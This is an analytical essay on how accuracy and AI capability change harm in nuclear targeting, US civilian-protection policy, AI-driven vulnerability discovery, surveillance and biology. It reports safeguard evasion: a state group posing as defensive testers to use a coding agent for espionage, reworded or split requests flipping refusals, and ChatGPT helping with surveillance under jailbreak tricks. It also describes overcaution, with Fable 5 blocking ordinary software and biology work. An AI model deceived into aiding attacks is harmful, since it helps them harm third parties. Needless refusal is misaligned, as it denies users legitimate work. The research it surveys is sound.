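Nuclear weapons are an extreme case. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better accuracy and sensors were making it easier for a state to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them. They also argued that a state might now do so without killing huge numbers of civilians.

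An inaccurate warhead needs a large explosion to be sure of destroying a hardened target such as a missile silo. If the fireball touches the ground, it lifts soil that comes down over a wide area as radioactive fallout. A very accurate warhead can be much smaller and can explode high enough to keep the fireball off the ground, so it produces little fallout. In the researchers' simulations of an attack on hardened sites in North Korea, large warheads exploding at ground level killed millions of people across the peninsula, while small, accurate ones killed very few.

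No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, partly because *h* is so large. A weapon that cuts *h* by a factor of thousands might therefore raise the number of uses, *N*, above zero. The break-even calculation for ordinary bombs doesn't work here, because any increase from zero is proportionally infinite.

Expected deaths give a better comparison, although we have to invent the probabilities. Suppose that in a crisis, a leader with only large warheads has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ordering a strike that kills two million people. That is 200 expected deaths. With small, accurate warheads, the strike would kill 1,000 people, but the leader's chance of ordering it rises to 1 in 50 because it looks much less terrible. That gives 20 expected deaths, a tenth as many.

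The attack might also miss one of the enemy's weapons. If this happens in 1 strike in 20, and the surviving weapon kills 500,000 people, retaliation adds 500 expected deaths with the small warheads and only 2.5 with the large ones. The more accurate weapon then causes more expected deaths overall. The result depends on how reliably the first strike works, which nobody can test in advance.

Defenders of low-yield weapons reply that these weapons make deterrence more believable, because an enemy may doubt that a government would ever kill millions of people. If so, accurate weapons might prevent the crisis, and a strike could become less likely. Some restraint also doesn't depend on the number of deaths. If Allison, Herzog and Sukin's finding on weapon types extends to nuclear strikes, part of the public would object to a nuclear strike even if it killed no more people than a conventional one.

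### American rules in 2026

The American government has recently loosened several parts of the system at once. Allam reported in ProPublica in March 2026 that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. In the example of the 100 targets, the first change affects the number of strikes much as a higher threshold would, and the second lengthens the list of candidates. Cuts to civilian-protection staff then removed some of the people who could improve or challenge the estimates.

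The Pentagon had been building a system to do that work. Its August 2022 action plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives. They included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a shared database of civilian-harm incidents, and *red teams*, independent groups that question whether a target is what planners believe it is. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May that the department had mostly completed seven objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other four.

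That month, senior officials proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the center. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no formal decision by April 2026, but most of the work had stopped. The steering committee had not met since December 2024. The Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for the database, which had been due to start in October 2025. The DoD Inspector General also found earlier problems, including slow hiring and a committee that took until the plan's final year to assign responsibility for each action. Because of these problems, the programme would probably have missed its deadline anyway.

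Despite the staffing changes, the law still requires the department to have and follow a policy on civilian casualties and to run the center. The Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the requirement for the center. The inspector general concluded that the department might no longer be able to comply with its own policy and recommended a plan to fix this. The Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that a plan was necessary, and a senior officer on the Joint Staff, which advises the secretary, maintained that the department was still meeting its legal duties. The inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had offered no new evidence for its position.

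The programme's defenders include many commanders. In WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026), the reporter Megan Rose described a poll that asked top commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping a small central office, and eliminating the programme. Hegseth gutted the programme over their unanimous objections. Officials defended it partly on military grounds, telling the inspector general that misidentification wastes munitions and that civilian deaths can prolong a conflict.

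*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work. Such an assistant could help a small team read more reports. But without the database, it has fewer organised records of past mistakes to draw on, and nobody can easily check its assessments against those records.

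It is unclear how many deaths the cuts caused. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, count hundreds of civilians killed by American forces since the cuts. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, argue that the retreat contributed to more civilian casualties and left victims without access to compensation. But American forces also fought large campaigns in Yemen and Iran in this period, and more strikes would have killed more civilians even with the full staff. Several things changed at once, as they did in Somalia, where strikes rose and fell with each president's rules.

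By late August 2026 the Pentagon was considering whether to restore part of the programme. In September a group of mostly Western countries met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war. The United States had co-founded the group but sent no delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

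## Finding software flaws and watching people

Searching software for flaws harms nobody directly, unlike an air strike, which can kill bystanders no matter who orders it. Both the software's owners and intruders can use the flaws it finds, so the effect of better detection depends on who has it and how quickly they can act on what they find.

### The race to repair a flaw

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner did not intend, and an *exploit* is code that takes advantage of it. To close a vulnerability, defenders must find it, confirm it is real, write a fix (a *patch*) and get users to install it. Attackers only need to find the flaw and write an exploit.

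Suppose attackers and defenders start looking for the same flaw on the same day, and each takes 30 days to find it. Attackers need another 20 days to write an exploit. Defenders need 10 days to confirm the flaw and 14 to write a patch. A bank with its own security team then installs the patch in 3 days, while a small hospital takes 60. Suppose an AI system then cuts the search and the writing of the exploit to one day each, but speeds up nothing else.

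| | Attackers ready | Bank patched | Hospital patched | Bank at risk | Hospital at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | day 50 | day 57 | day 114 | 7 days | 64 days |
| Both sides have AI | day 2 | day 28 | day 85 | 26 days | 83 days |
| Only defenders have AI | day 50 | day 28 | day 85 | none | 35 days |

When attackers and defenders both have the AI, the bank and the hospital install the patch sooner but are at risk for longer, because most of the defenders' work takes as long as before. When only defenders have it, the bank is safe before the attackers are ready, but the hospital still is not.

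A published patch also helps attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In the last row, the patch comes out on day 25. Attackers working from it with their old tools are ready on day 45, which leaves the hospital at risk for 40 days. If they can write the exploit in a day, the hospital is at risk for 59 days, almost the whole time it takes to install the patch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that one AI model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public.

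The software industry tries to protect users by keeping newly found flaws secret for a time. By convention, people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this works less well now because AI agents can build exploits from small public clues.

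Installing patches faster takes more than effort. Bono (2026) points out in *The Adversarial Discount* that defenders have to keep systems running and compatible while they change them, a constraint attackers don't have. A hospital that installs an untested patch, for example, may lose a working scanner.

### A contest and a real backlog

AI can do the early steps of fixing software well, finding flaws and writing patches for them. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems searched real open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. By DARPA's count, the systems in the August 2025 final found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43 of them. The contest did not include the later steps, such as a volunteer reviewing each patch or a hospital installing it.

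Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has since tried something similar on software in everyday use. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, and withheld it from the public. Under Project Glasswing, about 50 partners, mainly large technology, security and financial firms, could use the model to check their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

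Anthropic also searched for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The table compares the May figures from its public dashboard, as Openwall (2026) quoted them, with the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
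| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Some of those reports may be mistaken, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check. The dashboard notes that the existence of a patch does not mean users have installed it.

Confirmed flaws are also waiting to be reported. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 by November, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of them. That may leave up to about 4,100 unreported, although other people will have found some of these already. A list of them would be very useful to an attacker until they are repaired.

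VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, a figure that Poireault (2026) repeated in the trade press in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every patch that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repair. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that Anthropic's claim of 94.2% valid findings covers only the roughly 17% of findings that outside firms checked.

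VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws in time, which is the purpose of the project. It would be more informative if compared with the rate at which attackers used similar flaws that other people found.

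### Who does the repairs

Mozilla had over 100 developers working on Firefox for about two months. radare2, which has more than a million lines of code, has one main maintainer, who works on it as a hobby and writes under the name pancake. In autumn 2026 pancake asked Anthropic to scan it, and 372 reports arrived in one email. pancake tested them all and found no false alarms (*Myths in R2Land*, 2026). The project's policy is to fix and publish any known vulnerability within 24 hours.

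Maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data that many other programs rely on, had a worse experience. Of five flaws that Mythos reported in the spring, only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still undecided. Severity ratings can mislead maintainers too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If nearly every flaw is rated urgent, volunteers cannot use the ratings to decide which to repair first.

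Flaws get fixed much faster when the finder checks each one before reporting it, or owns the code. KIberblick runs a small scanning service and says 80% of its 120 reported findings have been fixed. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, using a weaker model than Mythos. Having staff and control over the code seems to matter more for fast repair than having the strongest model.

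### Was Mythos a leap?

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations published serious vulnerabilities at a rate 262% above their 2025 level, but Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The curl result supports that possibility, because other AI scanners had already been through the code. The radare2 result is evidence against it, because Mythos found hundreds more flaws after the maintainer had fixed everything that an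 OpenAI programme found earlier in the year.

If Epoch AI is right, Mythos improved most at writing exploits, a step that only attackers strictly need. Defenders also benefit from it, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos raises fewer false alarms. Removing the ability to write exploits would make the model less dangerous, but people like curl's maintainers would get more bad reports.

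### Cheap attacks on ordinary weaknesses

Organisations with weak basic security probably have the most to lose. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites findings that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in March 2026 about a simulated attack on a company. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and one full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished it. The agency noted that attacks by current models tend to be fairly easy to detect, but this helps only organisations that monitor their systems.

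According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the real AI-run campaigns observed so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. A small clinic was seldom worth attacking when an attack took days of a skilled person's time, but at £65 per attempt, an attacker can afford to target thousands of them.

### What differential access assumes

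IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes Glasswing as a form of differential access. Glasswing aims to keep the race described above in the situation shown in the table's third row for as long as possible.

In June 2026 Anthropic replaced its single restricted model with two versions of one model. The general public got Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, and a small group of defenders got Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted. Anthropic expected Fable's safeguards to act in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic kept the split in version 5.2 in November, when organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos.

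The policy helps only while attackers lack an equally good model. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test on a simulated company network, in which Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The closed models' lead may last months rather than years.

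The developer also has to tell defenders from attackers. In 2025 a state-sponsored group persuaded Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive testing, and used the agent for espionage against about 30 organisations. Using a stolen account is a simpler way to pass as a defender.

Even honest vetting can favour organisations that were already well defended. The first Glasswing partners were among the best-defended companies in the world. The partners' customers benefit from safer products, but many small organisations and volunteer projects had to wait. Anthropic has added about 150 organisations to the scheme, and it lets customers have Mythos 5 scan code they own without using the model directly. SecurityWeek reports that these customers receive a list of findings and suggested fixes, so a stolen account exposes less than direct access would. The list would still help anyone who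 falsely claimed to own the code.

Finally, defenders whose plans depend on the model need continued access to it. In June the American government required licences before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it turned the models off for everyone, and allied governments and businesses lost access without warning.

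### Judging a security request by its content

A developer that gives a model to the public must also decide which requests the model should refuse. Banning a whole topic, such as exploits, blocks the people who test and repair software. The stated purpose of a request is an unreliable guide because anyone can claim a good one. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests for exactly the same actions, with different introductions. All three refused one and carried out the other.

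They propose scoring the technical substance of a request on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete |
| Offensive risk | How much harm that attack could do |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer supplies |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this |

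Checking a company's code for common flaws is routine work for defenders and contributes little to an attack. A model contributes more if it also writes an exploit, and if it finds outside targets and attacks them, it carries out nearly the whole operation. A developer can set its own limit on how much the model may contribute, much as a commander sets a casualty threshold.

The framework counts defensive value across all users but assesses the offensive danger of a single answer, because a few skilled attackers cause much of the total harm. This seems reasonable for severe attacks. It fits low-effort, repeated attacks less well, because their harm comes from volume.

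Linder and colleagues admit that an attacker can split an operation into small requests that each look harmless, so a developer also has to watch patterns across requests and accounts. The scores are expert judgements, and the last dimension could count against a defender in an emergency, because a hospital technician responding to a break-in may need to do things that honest users rarely ask for.

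### Face recognition and a wrongful arrest

In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a still from the shop's video to his driving licence photograph. A security contractor then picked him out of a set of photographs, but the contractor had seen only the video, so this check relied on the same poor picture as the first. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and the case later collapsed. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described it that June in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*. In a 2024 settlement, the police agreed not to arrest anyone on a face recognition match alone.

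More accurate software would probably have spared Williams, but it also makes wider monitoring practical. Suppose a camera system scans 10,000 people a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, so officers receive ten false alerts a day. Software that wrongly flags only one in 100,000 would reduce that to one false alert every ten days. If the city then added cameras until it scanned a million people a day, officers would again receive ten false alerts a day, but the police could follow a hundred times as many people.

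When a government is looking for someone because of a protest, a correct match harms that person. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts linked to China that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for spotting human rights demonstrations on social media. Better accuracy would have made that tool more harmful.

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* tested how readily ChatGPT helps with surveillance. Between March and May 2026, the researchers wrote 110 requests, entered them on the free public website and read every answer. ChatGPT gave substantial guidance for 33 of 55 plainly worded requests and for 40 of 55 that used known tricks to get around safeguards. Requests to plan camera networks and similar infrastructure succeeded 80% of the time. In three cases, ChatGPT refused the request but gave working code for a narrower version of the task.

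The researchers chose the requests themselves and say that the set is not a representative sample, so the 60% success rate for plain requests doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT assists repression. Some of the requests, such as one for a face recognition system with many cameras, could come from an ordinary security firm, but others, such as one for a plan for hidden microphones in a block of flats, hardly could. Scoring by legitimate use, as Linder and colleagues do for security requests, would separate these two kinds better than a single success rate does.

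### What carries over from air strikes

Faster searching for software flaws left a queue of findings for people to check, much as it did with targets for air strikes. By November, Anthropic had sent most of its reports to maintainers without an outside check. Skipping that check does far less harm in software, where it wastes a volunteer's evening, than in air strikes, where it can kill a family.

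Rebound works differently in software. Each additional air strike adds to the risk for bystanders, but when defenders search more code, each flaw they repair is gone for everyone who installs the patch. More use can therefore reduce total harm, provided that repairs keep up with the flaws found. Multiplying the number of uses by the harm per use is not very informative here unless attackers' and defenders' uses are counted separately.

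Thresholds are also weaker in software. An air force that lowers its casualty threshold can hold its own pilots to it, but when a company tightens its model's refusal rules, an attacker can switch to a downloadable model.

Surveillance is more like the air war. Wider use can cancel a gain in accuracy, as with the city's cameras, and accuracy makes things worse when the user means to do harm, as it did when guided bombs hit the cranes at Hodeidah. But errors account for less of the harm from surveillance than from bombing, because people who are watched may stop attending protests or talking to journalists even if the software never misidentifies anyone.

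## Biological knowledge that serves medicine and weapons

Knowledge about viruses can stay dangerous for generations, whereas a software flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the patch. In 2005 scientists published the genetic sequence of the influenza virus that killed roughly 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. They published it because understanding the virus could help protect people from the next pandemic, but the publication can't be undone.

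Vaccine designers must understand how a virus spreads and which changes let it escape immunity, and anyone trying to make a virus worse would need the same knowledge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives further examples of this overlap. Makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

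Almost everyone who asks an AI system about biology means no harm, but a single exception could outweigh all the rest. Suppose ten million people use a system for biology, and one uses it to start an epidemic that kills a million. The average is 0.1 deaths per user, although the other 9,999,999 users hurt nobody. An air force can estimate deaths per strike from hundreds of past strikes, but there is no such record of AI-assisted epidemics, so estimates of the risk depend on judgement.

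In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the judgements of 272 AI experts. On average, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent it. This figure is of little use for judging the risk from biology alone, because the category combines biological weapons with hacking and other weapons, and a financial loss of $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

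### Testing models against virologists

The simplest way to look for uplift is to test what a model knows. SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its 279 questions cover practical problems in virology experiments, and 172 of them include images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore measures skills that a weapon maker would share with an ordinary virologist.

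Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick out every true one. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI and colleagues. They scored 21.1% on the questions without images. An expert who judges four out of five statements correctly gets no credit, so a low score doesn't mean that virologists usually fail at their work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in 2025 outscored 94% of the virologists, even in their own specialities.

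Models have kept improving. One that SecureBio tested before its release scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than any other the organisation had tested.

Safeguards can also distort the scores. SecureBio found that two leading models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two related test sets. Unless testers correct for refusals, a model that refuses questions it could answer looks the same as one that can't answer them.

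Zhang and colleagues had 57 biology novices do tasks with either several leading models or only the internet, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9. They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four tests that the experts had taken. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards.

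The study is small, and only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions. More importantly, all the work took place on a computer.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a type that gene therapists use. The researchers switched off the models' safety classifiers, and the staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

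The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. The table compares the results with two forecasts made in advance.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Everyone had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and it made no visible difference. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

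Results on the separate tasks were more favourable to AI. In growing human cells, the easiest of the later tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The researchers then combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It suggests that the benefit is modest and that a fourfold benefit, like the one on the computer tasks, is unlikely.

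Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. This makes sense if the hard part was handling delicate materials, which is easier to learn by watching. Novices also could not always tell when a model was wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists, who can spot errors and ask sharper questions, may gain much more from a model. If so, we can learn little from a trial of novices about the most worrying users, who already know some biology.

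The trial is also out of date because its participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. In some ways, though, the trial was easier than a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and its materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some tasks.

### What the 2026 system cards report

Developers publish *system cards*, which describe the tests they ran on a model before release. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results of an Anthropic virology trial from early 2026. Participants without the model scored an average of 0.27 out of 1, and those with its most capable version averaged 0.68. The work of the group with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for participants who used an earlier model, Claude Opus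 4.6.

Anthropic's assessment depends on two thresholds. The first broadly covers help that would let someone with basic training make a known weapon. The second, called CB-2, covers help that could replace the rare experts needed to make a worse weapon.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the biology results from the November card. Participants had 16 hours for a project. One of the two scenarios involved *bacteriophages*, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Both findings are opinions, not measurements of a group that worked without the model.

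Despite the speed, no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. According to the card, the model is very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas are new or which technical details matter. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but objects that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have counted as reaching it. He also doubts that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

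OpenAI's "High" category covers models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a 2025 product, OpenAI put the product in that category without definitive evidence that it belonged there. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* puts two of its 2026 models there too. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models might give novices such help.

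### What scientists gain, and lose when models refuse

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from tools built for biology. In August 2026, researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published a paper in *Science* showing that Evo, a family of models trained on DNA, could design complete, working viral genomes, as Park reported. The viruses were bacteriophages, which doctors can use against bacteria that resist antibiotics. In 2025 a team at MIT used generative AI to design two new antibiotics, each of which worked against a drug-resistant infection in mice, though neither these drugs nor the viruses are treatments yet.

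General-purpose models help too, and the same figures often measure both the benefit and the danger. If Mythos 5.2 lets a group finish 15 days of work in 16 hours, a team developing a phage treatment saves nearly three weeks, and a team with harmful aims could save the same time.

Refusals reduce these gains. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to help rewrite salmon, a widely used program for measuring gene activity, in another programming language. The model's safeguards rejected the request at once, though the work was ordinary software engineering on existing code.

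In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, the smaller AI system that decides what to block, and cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic found that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, so most of what the first version blocked must have been harmless, such as questions about symptoms or laboratory results.

Anthropic, however, continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirms that biologists and chemists on its academic plans had to use weaker models. In November, Turner (2026) still expected anyone doing real biology to run into the restrictions (*Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*).

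Nobody has published an estimate of how much this blocking has delayed research. Developers can count the questions they block, but not the experiments scientists gave up on, so estimates of the lost research are likely to be too low. The harm that blocking prevents is equally hard to observe.

### Filtering, classifiers and vetting

Developers have three main ways to keep people from using biology to cause harm. Each also removes some of the good uses.

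| Method | What the developer does | What goes with the danger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Leaves dangerous material out of training | Related knowledge, for every user | Users can supply the missing material |
| Classifiers | Blocks risky questions or answers | Research that resembles misuse | Works only while the developer runs the model |
| Vetted access | Lifts limits for approved users | Access for people without a recognised institution | An approved user may have bad intentions |

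*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Filtering left unrelated abilities intact. The filtered models resisted learning the missing material even when trained further on up to 300 million tokens, or pieces of text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after training.

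This matters most for models that anyone can download, because whoever runs such a model can leave out the classifier. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information in its prompt, for instance from a search tool. The experiment also provides little evidence about models hundreds of times larger, which may be able to work out the missing facts from ordinary biology.

Filtering is also the least selective of the three methods. It withholds the same knowledge from a vaccine researcher as from a terrorist, and vetting the researcher doesn't restore it. Modular training with GRAM could give approved users that knowledge, but its developers have tested it only on small models.

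Classifiers can distinguish more finely between safe and dangerous requests, but because dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests they refuse can still be harmless. Software that searches traffic for hostile vehicles has the same problem. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test in which the OpenAI model handled 99% of safe biology prompts correctly and refused 66% of high-risk ones. If the model received 100,000 safe questions and ten high-risk ones, and all its mistakes on safe questions were refusals, it would refuse about 1,000 harmless requests and seven dangerous ones. A false alarm here denies someone an answer but doesn't kill them, so a developer can reasonably tolerate many more false alarms than a bomber crew can.

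The share of dangerous requests that a model answers matters more because a person can reword a refused request and try again. If each rewording had an independent one-in-three chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 70% of the time. The best models in SecureBio's test refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts, which would reduce that chance to about 27%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer that monitors accounts over time may notice someone who keeps trying.

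Vetting means checking who is making a request. Anthropic manually checks whether an applicant's organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and keeps information secure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a recently expanded verification programme for biomedical organisations that want to use Mythos. Vetting favours established organisations, as it does in cybersecurity, and disadvantages new firms, independent scientists and small laboratories in poor countries.

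Working at a good institution is also an imperfect sign of good intentions. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who died before any trial. He was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory and would have passed most vetting schemes.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. KEYT reported the company's warning that beneficial research can give such people "plausible deniability". Because these users were scientists, the case shows why tests on novices cover only part of the danger. It also shows an advantage of running a model on the developer's own servers, since Anthropic could see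 what these users were doing and stop them.

### The attempt to weigh gain-of-function research

American officials faced a similar problem with *gain-of-function* research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities so that scientists can study them. In 2011 one team in the Netherlands and another in the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a human pandemic. A US government advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind in 2012 after seeing revised papers. The journals published both papers in full.

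In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS and ordered a formal assessment of their risks and benefits.

Experts disagreed widely about the most basic number, the risk that a laboratory would start a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014) started from the recorded rate of infections in American high-security laboratories, about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They multiplied this by the chance that one infection would spread widely, which they put at between 5% and 60%, and got a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that a laboratory did such work. They then multiplied that risk by the number of deaths a pandemic might cause, and got an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

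Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch experiments, replied in 2015 that average accident rates did not apply to a laboratory with extra precautions and vaccinated staff. His own calculation implied less than one such pandemic in billions of years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100,000, mainly because the two sides disagreed about how much the safeguards reduced the risk.

The government hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to do the official assessment, which ran to about a thousand pages. Its analysts judged that the data on accidents were too poor to estimate the absolute probability of a pandemic. They mostly compared the risks of altered viruses with those of natural strains and described the benefits in words, so the risks and benefits were never expressed in the same units. The advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small share of the research needed extra oversight.

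The assessment helped officials identify which experiments deserved the most concern, but it could not show whether the benefits justified the risk. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review, which covered only a few projects over the following years.

The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump ordered a new pause on federally funded research described in the order as dangerous gain-of-function work, and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. The National Institutes of Health identified dozens of projects that might have to stop. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. At the start of 2026 the pause was still in place, and there was no settled rule for deciding which experiments could resume.

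### Whether attackers have the advantage

How much these restrictions matter depends partly on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. People who think biology favours attackers point out that a contagious pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to reach billions of people one at a time. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argues in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that knowledge of dangerous viruses could soon enable many individuals to start a pandemic, and that scientists should avoid spreading that knowledge until defences are ready.

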